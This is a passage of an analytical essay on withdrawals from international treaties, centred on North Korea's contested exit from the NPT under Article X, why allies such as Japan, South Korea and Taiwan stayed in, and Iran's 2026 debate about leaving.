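Over seven years, fellow members ratified 7.9 per cent fewer agreements with the state that left than they otherwise would have. For a typical treaty with about 25 members, that means a total of about 339 ratifications instead of about 368. Schmidt also ran the test as if each exit had happened two years earlier and found no significant drop, so relations had apparently not begun to worsen before the exit. This check cannot rule out that a quarrel or change of government at the time of the exit, rather than the exit itself, damaged relations.

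The loss is about one ratification per member over seven years, which is a mild penalty. But the average may understate the reaction to a major arms-control exit, because the register includes many exits of no political importance. Schmidt also found a larger drop when an exit attracted more public attention.

His main sample contains only the first state to leave each treaty, so it does not test whether governments are more forgiving towards states that leave later. He got consistent results from a sample of all unilateral exits. This hints that later leavers also lose some cooperation, but that sample doesn't separate them from the first leavers.

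### When exits end an organization

If withdrawals often spread through most of a membership, organizations that lost a member should be more likely to collapse. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas tested this in their 2024 article with data on 532 organizations, 136 of which had ended by 2014. They used a survival model to estimate how an organization's risk of ending in a given year depended on withdrawals the year before and other factors.

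The article reports no statistically significant link between withdrawals in general and the end of an organization. Its estimate, converted from logarithms, is that a withdrawal multiplied an organization's risk of ending by about 1.6, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.4 to 6.4. The data are therefore compatible with no effect or a very large one. Only 7 per cent of the organizations that ended, or about ten, had previously lost a member.

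The number of states leaving in the same year had no significant effect either, contrary to what the earlier version, *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, argued. Because there are so few cases, neither version is strong evidence on this point.

The exit of a founding member was more clearly associated with collapse. The risk was about 5.3 times as high after such an exit, with an interval from 1.4 to about 20. But a founder may leave because the organization is already failing. Two founders of the International Tin Council, the United States and Brazil, declined to sign its renewed agreement in the early 1980s, after new technology had cut demand for tin. The council could not hold up the price and ended in 1990. It might well have failed even if both countries had stayed.

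By contrast, organizations were more likely to survive after an economically powerful state left, which the two researchers attribute to reforms, greater unity among the remaining members, or the powerful state's later return. The estimated risk of collapse after such an exit is almost zero. A result that extreme usually means that no organization in the sample ended in the year after such an exit, so it is a poor guide to the size of any benefit. The result is also consistent with the claim that powerful states' exits encourage others to leave, because an organization can lose several members and survive, as UNIDO did.

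### How far the findings apply to arms control

States seem to leave security treaties less readily than most others. Only nine of Schmidt's 222 first exits were from security treaties. His register contains 244 such treaties, so there was one first exit for every 27 of them, compared with one for every nine economic treaties and one for every five human rights treaties. Some treaties fall into more than one category, and the figures don't adjust for a treaty's age or number of members.

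Nine cases are too few to measure contagion. Even if one first exit in five caused another, there would be a 13 per cent chance (0.8⁹) of seeing no followers in nine cases. Schmidt added his case study of France and NATO because he had so few security withdrawals to analyse. All of these records end before the landmine exits of 2025 and 2026.

The most reassuring findings about organizations depend on conditions that arms control often lacks. A state that leaves an organization usually wants something different from the other members, so those that remain may find it easier to agree, and a smaller group can be easier to manage. But when a state leaves an arms-control treaty because it wants the banned weapon, the remaining members may agree more and still be in greater danger. UNIDO could cut staff when it lost American funding, but better management of a treaty cannot make up for a rival's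 lost restraint.

The low overall rate at which one withdrawal leads to others is therefore a reasonable first estimate of how likely a treaty party is to follow a state with which it has no dispute. The rate is probably too low for the departing state's rivals and neighbours, because it averages over hundreds of withdrawals that threatened nobody.

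## North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1993 to 2003

North Korea is the only state that has announced its withdrawal from the NPT, so its case is the only test of whether one state's withdrawal from that treaty leads others to leave. The test is awkward because the other parties have never agreed whether North Korea left in January 2003, in April 2003 or not at all. The disagreement stems from a withdrawal notice that North Korea gave in 1993 and suspended one day before it would have taken effect.

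### The drafting of Article X

Under Article X, a state may withdraw when, in its own judgement, "extraordinary events" bearing on the treaty's subject matter have put its supreme interests in danger. The state must give the other parties and the Security Council three months' notice and state its reasons.

Most of this wording is older than the NPT. Bunn and Timerbaev (2005), who both helped negotiate the NPT, trace it in *The Right to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)* to the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty. In 1963 Britain and the United States proposed a list of specific grounds for leaving, such as another party's breach, or nuclear tests by an outside state that endangered the withdrawing party. They had China in mind, because the US Senate might have rejected a treaty that kept the United States from testing if China began to. The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei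 Gromyko, wanted a general right to leave and no wording that hinted at China. Partly to avoid such a hint, the negotiators settled on "extraordinary events", a vague phrase that later helped North Korea.

In 1968, the United States and the Soviet Union added to the NPT's withdrawal clause a requirement that a withdrawing state notify the Security Council and state its reasons. Brazil objected that the Council's job was to keep the peace, not to oversee the procedure for leaving a treaty. The American delegate replied that the Council ought to discuss a situation that could affect international peace. The Soviet delegate added that the Council would work better if it heard the reasons directly from the withdrawing state. Brazil also wanted more permitted grounds for withdrawal, but few delegations supported it, and the text did not change.

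Bunn and Timerbaev conclude that the UN Security Council may delay or prevent a withdrawal that threatens the peace. This power comes from the UN Charter, and Article X of the treaty adds only early warning. Any of the Council's five permanent members can veto the use of this power.

### The first notice

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985. According to the International Peace Institute's *North Korea and the NPT*, the Soviet Union had apparently made membership a condition for supplying two reactors. The treaty requires a safeguards agreement, which North Korea did not sign until 1992. Once inspections began that May, the IAEA found signs that North Korea had separated more plutonium, which can fuel a bomb, than it had declared. The agency asked to take samples at two waste sites, and North Korea refused.

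In February 1993 the IAEA demanded special inspections, which would take its inspectors beyond the sites North Korea had declared. The agency had never used this power. The next month North Korea gave notice of withdrawal under Article X. It cited the inspectors' "lack of impartiality" and Team Spirit, a military exercise the United States and South Korea were holding.

During the notice period North Korea was still a party, but it refused to admit inspectors. The Security Council called on it to admit them and took no further action when it refused, because China would not agree to anything stronger. The United States opened direct talks instead. On 11 June 1993, 89 days into the notice period, the two governments issued a joint statement in which North Korea suspended its withdrawal for as long as it thought necessary.

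### The freeze and its collapse

The dispute over inspections continued after the suspension. In May 1994 North Korea unloaded the fuel from its reactor at Yongbyon without inspectors present, although the IAEA had said it needed to be there to work out how much plutonium the reactor had made in earlier years. The United States seriously considered military action. Former President Jimmy Carter helped calm the crisis in June, and in October the two countries concluded the Agreed Framework.

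Under this deal North Korea froze its plutonium production, let the IAEA monitor the freeze, and promised to eventually dismantle the facilities. It also promised to remain a party to the NPT (du Preez and Potter, 2003, *North Korea's Withdrawal From the NPT*). In return the United States promised fuel oil, two reactors less suited to making weapons material, better relations, and formal assurances against nuclear attack.

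The freeze held for eight years, but the IAEA never managed to check North Korea's original declaration. Mohamed ElBaradei, the agency's director general, later complained that North Korea had used the deal to claim a "unique status" under the NPT that excused it from full inspection. The agency's governing bodies rejected the claim, according to his account, which is reproduced in Disarmament Diplomacy's *No Breakthrough in North Korean Nuclear Crisis* (2003).

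In October 2002 American officials said that North Korea had admitted to a secret programme for enriching uranium, the other route to a bomb. North Korea later denied having said so. The international consortium carrying out the deal stopped fuel oil shipments in November. Kerr reported in *North Korea Quits NPT, Says It Will Restart Nuclear Facilities* that North Korea announced on 12 December that it was restarting the frozen plants. It cut the IAEA's seals, obstructed its cameras and expelled its inspectors on 31 December. On 6 January 2003 the agency's Board of Governors unanimously gave North Korea another chance to comply.

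North Korea answered four days later. Its statement, reprinted in the Acronym Institute's *North Korea Announces Withdrawal from NPT, January 10*, declared the "automatic and immediate effectuation" of the withdrawal the country had suspended in 1993 and declared it free of its safeguards agreement. The government said it had no intention of producing nuclear weapons and offered to prove this to the United States through separate inspections. North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in October 2006.

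### Whether one day was enough

North Korea's case for leaving on 11 January 2003 has four steps:

1. The notice of March 1993 started the three months that Article X requires.
2. The suspension of June 1993 stopped the clock after 89 days but did not cancel the notice.
3. North Korea could restart the clock whenever it chose.
4. When it did so on 10 January 2003, one day was left.

North Korea's 1993 notice went to the other parties and the Security Council and gave reasons, so it started the notice period, at least if the reasons were good enough. North Korea suspended the notice that June. A state may revoke a notice of withdrawal before it takes effect, but neither Article X nor the Vienna Convention provides for suspending one. Bunn and Timerbaev treat the suspension as a revocation, which would have left North Korea with no notice period to resume.

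Article X gives every other party three months' warning of a withdrawal, and two governments cannot waive that for the rest. This holds even though North Korea could cite the joint statement, in which the United States agreed to language recording a suspension. North Korea's 1994 promise to remain a party is also hard to reconcile with a notice that was still pending. North Korea argued that Washington had broken its own commitments first, which may explain why it wanted to leave but does not keep the 1993 notice in effect.

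The strongest reason to reject the claim that North Korea could resume its suspended notice where it left off is that any other party could then do the same. A state could give notice, suspend it on the eighty-ninth day, and from then on be able to leave overnight, so the notice period would no longer protect anyone.

North Korea also gave new reasons for withdrawing in 2003. In its letter to the other parties, it complained that President George W. Bush had placed it in an "axis of evil" and that the United States was preparing a pre-emptive strike. As Bunn and Timerbaev observe, neither complaint was in the 1993 notice. Because that notice covered only the reasons given in it, North Korea had to give a new notice and wait three months if it wanted to rely on the new ones.

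Most observers read the January letter as a new notice of withdrawal. ElBaradei said on the day of the announcement that a withdrawal could take effect only after three months, and du Preez and Potter reported in April that the general view was that it would take effect on 10 April 2003. This reading repairs the defect, because North Korea had written to the parties and the Security Council, had given reasons, and did not change its mind.

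The law professor Frederic Kirgis suggested another possibility in *North Korea's Withdrawal from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty* (2003). According to Kirgis, Article X words the notice as a promise, and a state that breaks the promise may still have left the treaty. On this view, the withdrawal might have taken effect at once, and any state that could show harm from the missing notice could claim reparation. Kirgis did not commit himself to this view, and it is hard to reconcile with the purpose of the clause, since a state in a hurry could skip the notice period and pay any reparation afterwards.

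### Whether the reasons met the standard

Bunn and Timerbaev think North Korea's reasons fell short in both 1993 and 2003. They argue that Team Spirit was not extraordinary, because the United States and South Korea had exercised together many times, and that it had no obvious link to the spread of nuclear weapons, since the United States had removed its own from South Korea in 1991. They also argue that the charge of biased inspectors, even if true, had nothing to do with the treaty's subject matter. This last argument is weak because the NPT relies on inspection, which makes a complaint about inspectors relevant to its subject. It is much more doubtful that biased inspectors could jeopardize a country's supreme interests. The reasons given in 2003 look stronger, at least formally, because fear of a pre-emptive nuclear attack concerns both nuclear weapons and national survival.

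Kirgis thinks it makes no difference whether the accusations were true, because the withdrawing state judges its own reasons. Customary law might require the state to act in good faith, but the NPT establishes no body to decide whether it has.

The drafting history partly supports both sides. The duty to state reasons to the Council suggests that the negotiators expected somebody to assess them. But the British and American draft of 1963 listed specific grounds for withdrawal, and Egypt argued in 1966 that withdrawal should depend on events such as another party's breach, not on the withdrawing state's absolute discretion. The final text contains no such limits. The other parties can therefore judge the reasons for themselves and decide how to treat the state that leaves, but it is hard to read Article X as letting them declare the withdrawal void. The United States came close to conceding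 this in 2005, when it told the other parties that withdrawal was a "sovereign right". Bunn and Timerbaev protested that this contradicted its position in the original negotiations.

Article X does not make compliance a condition of withdrawal, so North Korea's existing violations did not bar it from leaving. It seems unjust that a state caught breaking the treaty can then escape it by giving notice, but a rule that kept violators in would bind them indefinitely, and only on paper. Several governments proposed in 2005 that a state should remain responsible after withdrawal for its earlier breaches, which presupposes that a violator can leave.

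These arguments make 11 January 2003 the least convincing date for North Korea's withdrawal. It probably remained a party until 10 April and then ceased to be one, but stayed liable for what it had done before. A government that thinks other parties are entitled to reject the stated reasons for withdrawing can consistently hold that North Korea never left.

### What the institutions did

The date of withdrawal mattered immediately to the IAEA because North Korea's safeguards agreement was to last only as long as it was a party to the NPT. By Pyongyang's count, the agreement had ended on 11 January. If the three months' notice still had to run, North Korea owed the agency full access until April. Carlson (2003), in *The crisis in North Korea*, identifies the later date as the basis on which the Board of Governors acted on 12 February, when it declared North Korea in further non-compliance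 and reported it to the Security Council. The vote was 31 to 0, with Russia and Cuba abstaining. The Board could have reported the seals broken in December in any case, but the longer notice period allowed it to treat the breach as continuing.

The Security Council received the report on 19 February and passed it to a group of experts. On 8 April China blocked a statement criticizing North Korea, saying the statement would complicate diplomacy. The Council met behind closed doors the next day, and its president told reporters that members were concerned. The notice period for North Korea's withdrawal expired on 10 April.

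China and Russia wanted the United States and North Korea to negotiate directly, and the Iraq war had split the Security Council. North Korea had also warned that it would regard sanctions as an act of war. The Council imposed them only after the nuclear test of 2006. In 2003 the Council had the full three months' notice that the drafters of Article X intended and still did not agree on any text, so North Korea's attempt to cut the notice period to one day can hardly have prevented a response.

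Kucia's *NPT Meeting Confronts New Nuclear Threats* reports that the treaty's depositaries, the United States, Britain and Russia, could not agree on how to treat North Korea's status when 10 April came. This left the problem to the parties, who began a meeting in Geneva on 28 April to prepare for the 2005 Review Conference, the treaty's five-yearly assessment. The parties were divided too. The chairman, the Hungarian ambassador László Molnár, feared a "procedural quagmire" and kept North Korea's nameplate in the room, but in his own custody rather than among those of the parties.

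The second preparatory meeting for the 2005 Review Conference produced no specific reaction to North Korea's withdrawal. Du Preez called the collective response "surprisingly weak" in *The Second NPT PrepCom for the 2005 Review Conference*. Japan and South Korea, which had the most to fear from a North Korean bomb, joined China and Russia in objecting to stronger language. They may have thought that a condemnation would make it harder to persuade North Korea to return to the treaty.

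### A status that nobody has settled

The chair of the 2005 Review Conference also kept North Korea's nameplate aside, and UN documents still listed the country as a party before the 2010 conference, with a note that its status was uncertain. The International Peace Institute offers several explanations for this reluctance to acknowledge the withdrawal. If North Korea ever came back, the treaty's history would then include no official exit. Acknowledging the exit would also force governments to choose between doing nothing and punishing North Korea for using a right that Article X gives it. Doing nothing would suggest that a state may prepare a weapons programme as a member and then leave.

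Correcting the date would have led to the same difficulty, because a depositary that insisted on the full three months' notice would have implied that the withdrawal became valid at the end of that period. To reject the one-day notice without accepting the withdrawal, it would also have had to rule that North Korea's reasons were inadequate, and the governments concerned did not agree about that.

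Because the legal status of North Korea's withdrawal was left unclear, another government that wanted to leave could not cite it as an exit the parties had accepted as lawful, but it could see that a state had claimed to leave on one day's notice and that no institution had ruled the claim wrong. The uncertainty also gave North Korea something to bargain with. In September 2005, in talks with the United States and four neighbours, it promised to return to the NPT, but the agreement soon ran into trouble.

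North Korea regards its withdrawal as final. On 6 May 2026, during that year's Review Conference, its UN ambassador, Kim Song, said the NPT would not bind it "under any circumstances whatsoever", according to The Straits Times' *North Korea says it is not bound by nuclear non-proliferation treaty*. The Asia Business Daily reports that he called the withdrawal "a legitimate process" and that North Korea had made similar statements at the 2022 conference. In September a vice foreign minister told the UN General Assembly that the country's nuclear status was permanent "both physically and legally", according to The Korea Times' *Senior NK diplomat says nuclear status can never be reversed* (2026).

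During the 2026 conference, the Arms Control Association, an American research and advocacy group, wrote in *Into the Final Week* that the other parties do not recognize North Korea's withdrawal as valid under Article X. The record from 2003 is less definite. Many observers then expected the withdrawal to take effect in April, and the depositaries reached no common position. Many governments do talk about the withdrawal the way the Association describes. Dozens issued a joint statement of concern about North Korea at the 2026 conference, as they had at several earlier ones.

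Australia, Canada, Japan and South Korea wanted the final draft of the 2026 NPT Review Conference to call on North Korea to give up its nuclear weapons. Russia objected that "this issue is closed", and Iran supported Russia, according to Sethi and Samudra's *The NPT's Ownership Crisis* (2026). The last version of the text did not mention North Korea. The omission had no formal effect, because the conference ended on 22 May without adopting a final document, the third in a row to do so. The conference president said that wording about Iran was a very important reason for this outcome, according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026).

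China has been more careful than Russia. In November 2026 its ambassador in Seoul said that all states must uphold the NPT's authority and integrity, and a senior South Korean official said that Beijing had never called North Korea a nuclear-weapon state (Kim, 2026, *Chinese Embassy reiterates support for Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty regarding North Korea*). But Russia is a depositary of the treaty as well as a permanent member of the Security Council. If Russia and other parties come to treat North Korea's nuclear status as settled, a state that later withdraws will have much of the precedent that Molnár avoided setting when he put North Korea's nameplate away.

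## Why no other party followed North Korea out

In February 2003, a month after North Korea announced its withdrawal, the CIA director George Tenet told a US Senate committee that the "domino theory" of the new century might well be nuclear. He expected more countries to seek the bomb as they saw their neighbours and rivals get it. In 2004, a panel advising the UN Secretary-General warned that a "cascade of proliferation" could follow if the treaty continued to erode.

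Two days before North Korea's notice period ran out, Du Preez and Potter wrote that its exit could trigger further defections, but they expected little change from its neighbours in the short to medium term. They warned that if North Korea separated more plutonium or tested a weapon, Japan might develop some nuclear capability, which could in turn affect China, India and Pakistan, with repercussions in Taiwan and South Korea.

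North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006 and five more by 2017. Yet by late November 2026 no other state had given notice of withdrawal from the NPT, and Japan, South Korea and Taiwan still had no nuclear weapons.

The absence of other exits doesn't show that no state came close to leaving. Japan and South Korea, the two parties most exposed to a North Korean bomb, have spent about 47 years combined in the treaty since April 2003. If each had run a 2 per cent risk of leaving every year, there would still be a 39 per cent chance (0.98⁴⁷) that neither would have left by now. What the governments could have built, and what they argued about, is better evidence of how close they came.

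### Japan

Japan had the most material for weapons. It owns about 44 tonnes of separated plutonium, with nearly 9 tonnes in Japan and the rest in Britain and France. The IAEA counts 8 kilograms as enough for one bomb, so the domestic stock alone is enough for about a thousand. This plutonium came from power reactors, so it is harder to use in weapons than plutonium made for that purpose, and Japan would still have to design and build a warhead. But Japan also enriches uranium and launches large solid-fuel rockets, and few analysts doubt that it could build nuclear weapons.

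Since 1967 Japanese governments have followed three principles: not to possess nuclear weapons, not to make them and not to allow them into the country. The most serious challenge after North Korea's exit came in October 2006, when the foreign minister, Taro Aso, and the ruling party's policy chief, Shoichi Nakagawa, said Japan should at least discuss having a bomb. The prime minister, Shinzo Abe, ruled it out. Nine days after North Korea's nuclear test that month, Condoleezza Rice, the US secretary of state, repeated in Tokyo the American promise to defend Japan by every means, including nuclear ones, and the argument died down.

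It was the test that set off this argument. The withdrawal three years earlier had produced nothing comparable.

The subject came up again in late 2025, when Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi would not promise to keep all three of Japan's non-nuclear principles unchanged. In December, an unnamed official in her office told reporters that Japan should have nuclear weapons. The government answered that its policy had not changed. The principle most in doubt was the ban on letting nuclear weapons into Japan. Dropping it would allow American weapons into the country, which would tie Japan more closely to the American arsenal and would not require it to leave the NPT.

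### South Korea

In the early 1970s, after the United States withdrew a division of troops from South Korea, President Park Chung-hee began a secret nuclear weapons programme and arranged to buy a French plant for separating plutonium. Washington found out, called the alliance into question and threatened to delay finance for South Korean reactors. South Korea ratified the NPT in 1975 and gave up the plan to buy the French plant the next year. In 2004 it admitted that its scientists had later separated a little plutonium and enriched a little uranium without telling the IAEA.

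South Korea has missiles, engineers and spent reactor fuel, but no plant for enriching uranium or separating plutonium. Estimates of how long it would need to build a first weapon range from several months to several years, and politicians who favour a bomb tend to cite the shorter ones.

South Korean public support for a national nuclear weapon rose from 56 per cent in 2010 to about 70 per cent in 2022 and 76 per cent in 2025, according to polls by the Asan Institute, a think tank in Seoul. Those respondents did not have to weigh any consequences, though. In a 2023 survey by the Korea Institute for National Unification, a state research body, about 60 per cent were in favour, but support fell below 40 per cent once interviewers mentioned drawbacks such as sanctions or the loss of the American alliance. Among South Korean officials, scholars and business people surveyed in 2024 by the Center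 for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, only 34 per cent were in favour and 53 per cent were against. Elite opinion probably matters more here, since ministers and officials would have to handle the consequences.

In January 2023 President Yoon Suk-yeol said publicly that South Korea might acquire its own nuclear weapons if the threat from the North grew worse. Three months later he and President Joe Biden issued the Washington Declaration, in which Yoon reaffirmed South Korea's obligations under the NPT. The United States promised more visible deployments and set up a Nuclear Consultative Group, in which South Korean officials discuss the role of American nuclear weapons in their country's defence. In July a US submarine armed with ballistic missiles called at Busan, the first such visit in four decades.

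South Korea accepted restraint in return for American protection, and Yoon's remark in January had improved his bargaining position. The agreement changed few minds at home, as the Asan figure for 2025 shows, but it gave the government a reason not to act on the polls.

Yoon's successor, Lee Jae-myung, who took office in June 2025, has rejected nuclear weapons. He has instead sought nuclear-powered submarines and the ability to enrich uranium and reprocess spent fuel, both of which South Korea lacks. In November 2025 the United States approved the submarine plans and said it supported a process leading to civil enrichment and reprocessing.

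### Taiwan

Taiwan started its programme in response to China's first nuclear test, in 1964. It bought a research reactor from Canada that was well suited to making plutonium, but in the 1970s the United States made it stop work on separating the plutonium. In 1988 Chang Hsien-yi, a deputy head of Taiwan's nuclear research institute who had been informing the CIA, left for the United States. American officials then had the reactor shut down.

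If Taiwan tried to leave the NPT, other parties might dispute whether it could validly give notice, because most governments do not recognize it as a state. Taiwan ratified the treaty in 1970 and lost its seat at the United Nations the next year, but it still accepts IAEA inspections and considers itself bound by the treaty.

Du Preez and Potter expected any Taiwanese interest in a bomb to depend on China, which had been a nuclear power for almost forty years when North Korea left. They include Taiwan among the places that benefit from American nuclear protection but note that it has no formal guarantee, so guarantees do not easily explain its restraint. The United States sells Taiwan arms and is deliberately vague about whether it would fight for it. A Taiwanese nuclear weapons programme would put that support at risk and might bring on the war it was meant to prevent because, according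 to the US Defense Department, China has said it might use force if Taiwan acquired nuclear weapons.

### Protection and pressure

Philipp Bleek and Eric Lorber tested the effect of guarantees in *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation* (2014). They used records of when states began to explore, pursue and acquire nuclear weapons to estimate whether states with a guarantee were less likely to take each step in a given year, and found that they were. Their case study of South Korea is consistent with this, since Park's programme began when the American commitment looked weaker.

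Great powers choose which states to protect, which complicates comparisons between states with and without guarantees. A patron may prefer allies that are already compliant, which would exaggerate the effect of a guarantee. But it also tends to protect states with dangerous neighbours, which would hide some of that effect. South Korea is useful evidence because the same country sought a bomb when protection seemed to be shrinking and settled for consultation when protection grew.

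An ally can also threaten sanctions, and Nicholas Miller argues that this threat works mostly by deterring countries before sanctions are imposed. In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), he studied a worldwide sample of countries from 1950 to 2000, together with the South Korean and Taiwanese programmes. From the late 1970s, once US law made sanctions on would-be nuclear states credible, countries that depended heavily on the United States no longer started weapons programmes. Those that still tried were mostly isolated regimes with little to lose, and sanctions seldom stopped them. Sanctions therefore look ineffective if one counts only the cases in which Washington imposed them.

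Researchers disagree more sharply about reactive proliferation, the idea that one state's bomb makes others want one. Bleek subtitled his 2010 doctoral dissertation *Why Nuclear Dominoes Rarely Fall*. William Potter, who co-wrote the 2003 forecast, and Gaukhar Mukhatzhanova came to a similar view in *Forecasting Nuclear Proliferation in the 21st Century* (2010). They commissioned studies of what might lead individual countries to reconsider their nuclear policies, and found little support for the idea that one new nuclear state would readily set off a chain of others.

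Miller objected in *Nuclear Dominoes: A Self-Defeating Prophecy?* (2014). He found that several governments moved towards a nuclear weapon in response to China's 1964 test, and that American officials worked to stop them because they feared such weapons would spread from one country to the next. If he is right, that spread has been limited partly because fear of it led to efforts to prevent it.

If Washington held back governments that wanted to follow North Korea, as Miller argues, the treaty is at risk when Washington loses interest, but it is safe if most never wanted to leave. Miller's account fits Taiwan and South Korea well. The opposing view fits most other parties better, because nobody had to restrain Brazil or Egypt after 2003. Neither side studied treaty withdrawals specifically, and a government can react to a rival's bomb without giving notice of withdrawal under Article X.

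### Sanctions and reactor fuel

The Security Council adopted Resolution 1718 five days after North Korea's nuclear test in October 2006. The resolution banned trade with North Korea in heavy weapons, nuclear and missile goods, and luxuries, and demanded that the country retract its withdrawal. By the end of 2017, later resolutions had also banned North Korean exports of coal, iron, seafood and textiles and capped the country's imports of refined oil. China's recorded purchases from North Korea fell by about 90% between 2016 and 2018.

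Other governments could see the sanctions that North Korea's bomb had brought. Even much milder sanctions would be very painful for South Korea, whose exports are worth around two-fifths of its economic output. But sanctions cannot explain why no other party left in the first three and a half years after North Korea's withdrawal, because the Security Council had not yet imposed any. When it did, it was responding to the weapon rather than the withdrawal. The Council also sanctioned Iran in December 2006, while Iran was a party to the NPT, so membership does not protect a state that the Council believes is working on a bomb. Other governments could therefore learn much more from the record about the consequences of a nuclear test than about those of withdrawal.

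North Korea also kept its weapons and its government. A leader who fears invasion more than poverty may see that as a fair exchange.

Leaving the NPT would directly cut off most parties' imports of reactors and nuclear fuel. Since 1992 the main exporting countries have agreed not to sell either to a state without nuclear weapons unless all its nuclear material is under IAEA safeguards, and for most parties the safeguards agreement lasts only as long as membership. South Korea gets about a third of its electricity from reactors that run on imported uranium, and it sells reactors abroad. North Korea had no working power reactors to lose in 2003, and the two it had been promised were years from completion.

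This explanation works well for South Korea and fairly well for Japan, though reactors can run for a year or more on fuel already loaded and stored. It now explains much less about Taiwan, which shut its last operating power reactor in May 2025 and still shows no sign of seeking a bomb.

### An exit that surprised few people

Du Preez and Potter thought North Korea's withdrawal was not very surprising. The country had already given notice of withdrawal in 1993, and outsiders widely believed it had enough plutonium for one or two bombs.

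A withdrawal that other parties already expect should influence them less than one that surprises them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a neighbour's acquiring nuclear weapons would do a state 10 units of harm, and that the state's officials already put the chance of this at 80 per cent. If the neighbour's withdrawal raises their estimate to 90 per cent, the expected harm rises from 8 to 9. If a trusted neighbour had withdrawn instead, and raised their estimate from 5 to 60 per cent, the expected harm would have risen from 0.5 to 6, which is more than five times the increase.

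This helps explain why no other party left in 2003, but not why North Korea's neighbours stayed after its 2006 nuclear test removed the remaining doubt.

The last explanation is that hardly any parties were close to leaving. Most of the 187 others had neither the means to build a nuclear weapon nor an enemy that gave them reason to, and North Korea threatened few of them. Du Preez and Potter considered South Africa, Egypt, Brazil, Argentina and Ukraine, all of which had once possessed or pursued nuclear weapons, and judged that none was likely to reconsider its decision to forgo them. Libya, which had a secret nuclear weapons programme, gave it up in December 2003, eleven months after North Korea announced its withdrawal.

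The great majority of parties had no motive to leave, which largely explains why they stayed. Japan and South Korea did have a motive, and the best explanation for their restraint is that the United States protected them and they stood to lose by defying it. Taiwan's case suggests that the prospect of such losses can be enough without a formal promise of protection. Sanctions on North Korea probably strengthened these reasons for restraint from 2006, but South Korea and Taiwan had ended their weapons programmes long before.

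Other parties' decision to stay in the treaty depends on conditions that can change. In 2016 Donald Trump, then a candidate for president, suggested that Japan and South Korea might be better off with their own nuclear weapons. If the US government took that position, it would weaken both its promise to defend these allies and its threat to punish them for seeking nuclear weapons.

### Iran

These restraints apply only weakly to Iran, the party that has talked most about leaving. It has no nuclear-armed protector, is already under heavy sanctions, and has only one nuclear power station, at Bushehr, which runs on Russian fuel.

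Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and nuclear facilities came under attack again in the war that began on 28 February 2026, according to Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026). One day before the 2025 attacks, the IAEA's Board of Governors had found Iran in non-compliance for failing to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites. The Board then three times put off reporting this to the Security Council, according to ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council*. It reported Iran on 9 September 2026 by 23 votes to 3, with 8 abstentions. Russia, China and Niger voted against, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. Russia and China can veto any action by the Council, so the referral was unlikely to lead to much.

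In Iran, the lawmaker Hossein Ali Haji Deligani cited the referral and the attacks when he told parliament that an urgent withdrawal bill was waiting for the speaker's approval, Mehr News Agency reported. By October, another lawmaker counted ten such bills, according to Tabnak's report *نباید در دام ساخت بمب اتمی بیفتیم/ خطر جنگ دوباره جدی است*. An organization of university professors drafted one that would make withdrawal automatic if anyone attacked Iran's nuclear sites, because parliament might be unable to meet during a war. The group hopes the bill will deter an attack, according to ABNA's *اگر NPT جاسوسی کا ذریعہ بنے تو اس کی رکنیت پر نظرثانی*. Even with such a law, Iran would still have to give the other parties three months' notice under Article X.

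In November the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses Iran's supreme leader, called on officials to examine withdrawal. It also asked for a new defence doctrine and the "necessary deterrence capabilities" in the same statement, which is quoted in Tehran Times' *Assembly of Experts calls revision of Iran's defense doctrine an inevitable necessity*.

The number of bills is a poor measure of how close Iran is to leaving, because parliament is waiting for the leadership to decide. On 23 November Ebrahim Azizi, who chairs the parliament's security committee, said its members would pass a withdrawal bill quickly once the state had decided, according to TASS's *Iran's Parliament ready to expedite legislation on NPT withdrawal*. The foreign ministry's spokesman, Esmail Baghaei, said the same day that Iran was still a party to the treaty and had not decided to withdraw, according to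 Sputnik's *伊朗外交部：伊朗目前仍是《不扩散核武器条约》缔约国，尚未决定退出* (2026).

Iran has also threatened to leave before and then stayed, which is a reason to discount its threats somewhat. In January 2020 the foreign minister, Javad Zarif, said Iran would leave the NPT if European governments took its case to the Security Council. In 2025 they did, and UN sanctions came back into force, but Iran stayed. It stayed again after the referral of September 2026. Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, has since said in an interview that the decision depends on American conduct, according to Xinhua's *Iran's decision on NPT withdrawal depends on U.S. behavior* (2026). Sputnik reports that he has also said Iran might leave if military action against it resumed, a kind of threat that is useful only while Iran remains a member.

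### Whether Iran is copying North Korea

Many people outside Iran think North Korea has set an example for Iran to follow. Kim Jong Un encouraged the idea in March 2026, three weeks into the Iran war, when he told his parliament that events had justified keeping nuclear weapons. In *The Iran war will provoke a new nuclear age* (Stallard 2026), the analyst Ankit Panda says people keep contrasting North Korea with Iraq, Iran and Libya.

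Iranian officials give other reasons. The lawmakers and clerics who want to leave cite the bombing, the threats and the IAEA. Baghaei complained in October that Iran had been attacked despite being a party since 1970 and keeping its obligations, according to Sputnik Iran's *بقائی* (2026). The IAEA's Board disputes that Iran kept its obligations, but the complaint is about Iran's own treatment. Few governments would want to name North Korea as a model, though, so its absence from their stated reasons is only modest evidence.

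The timing is stronger evidence against North Korea's influence on Iran. Iran's interest in a bomb is older than North Korea's exit. Former president Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani admitted that it went back to the war with Iraq in the 1980s, according to an NDTV opinion article, *Is Iran Becoming The Next 'North Korea'?* For more than two decades after 2003, Iran could see that North Korea had left and survived, but it did not follow. In 2015 it accepted a deal under which it shipped out 97 per cent of its enriched uranium. The United States abandoned that deal in 2018. The campaign to leave the NPT grew to its present size only after the attacks of 2025 and 2026.

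If Iran leaves, the main cause will almost certainly be the war. North Korea's example may still make it easier for advocates of a bomb to argue that the outcome would be bearable. But that example is about having weapons, and it doesn't show that leaving the treaty is safe for a state that has none.

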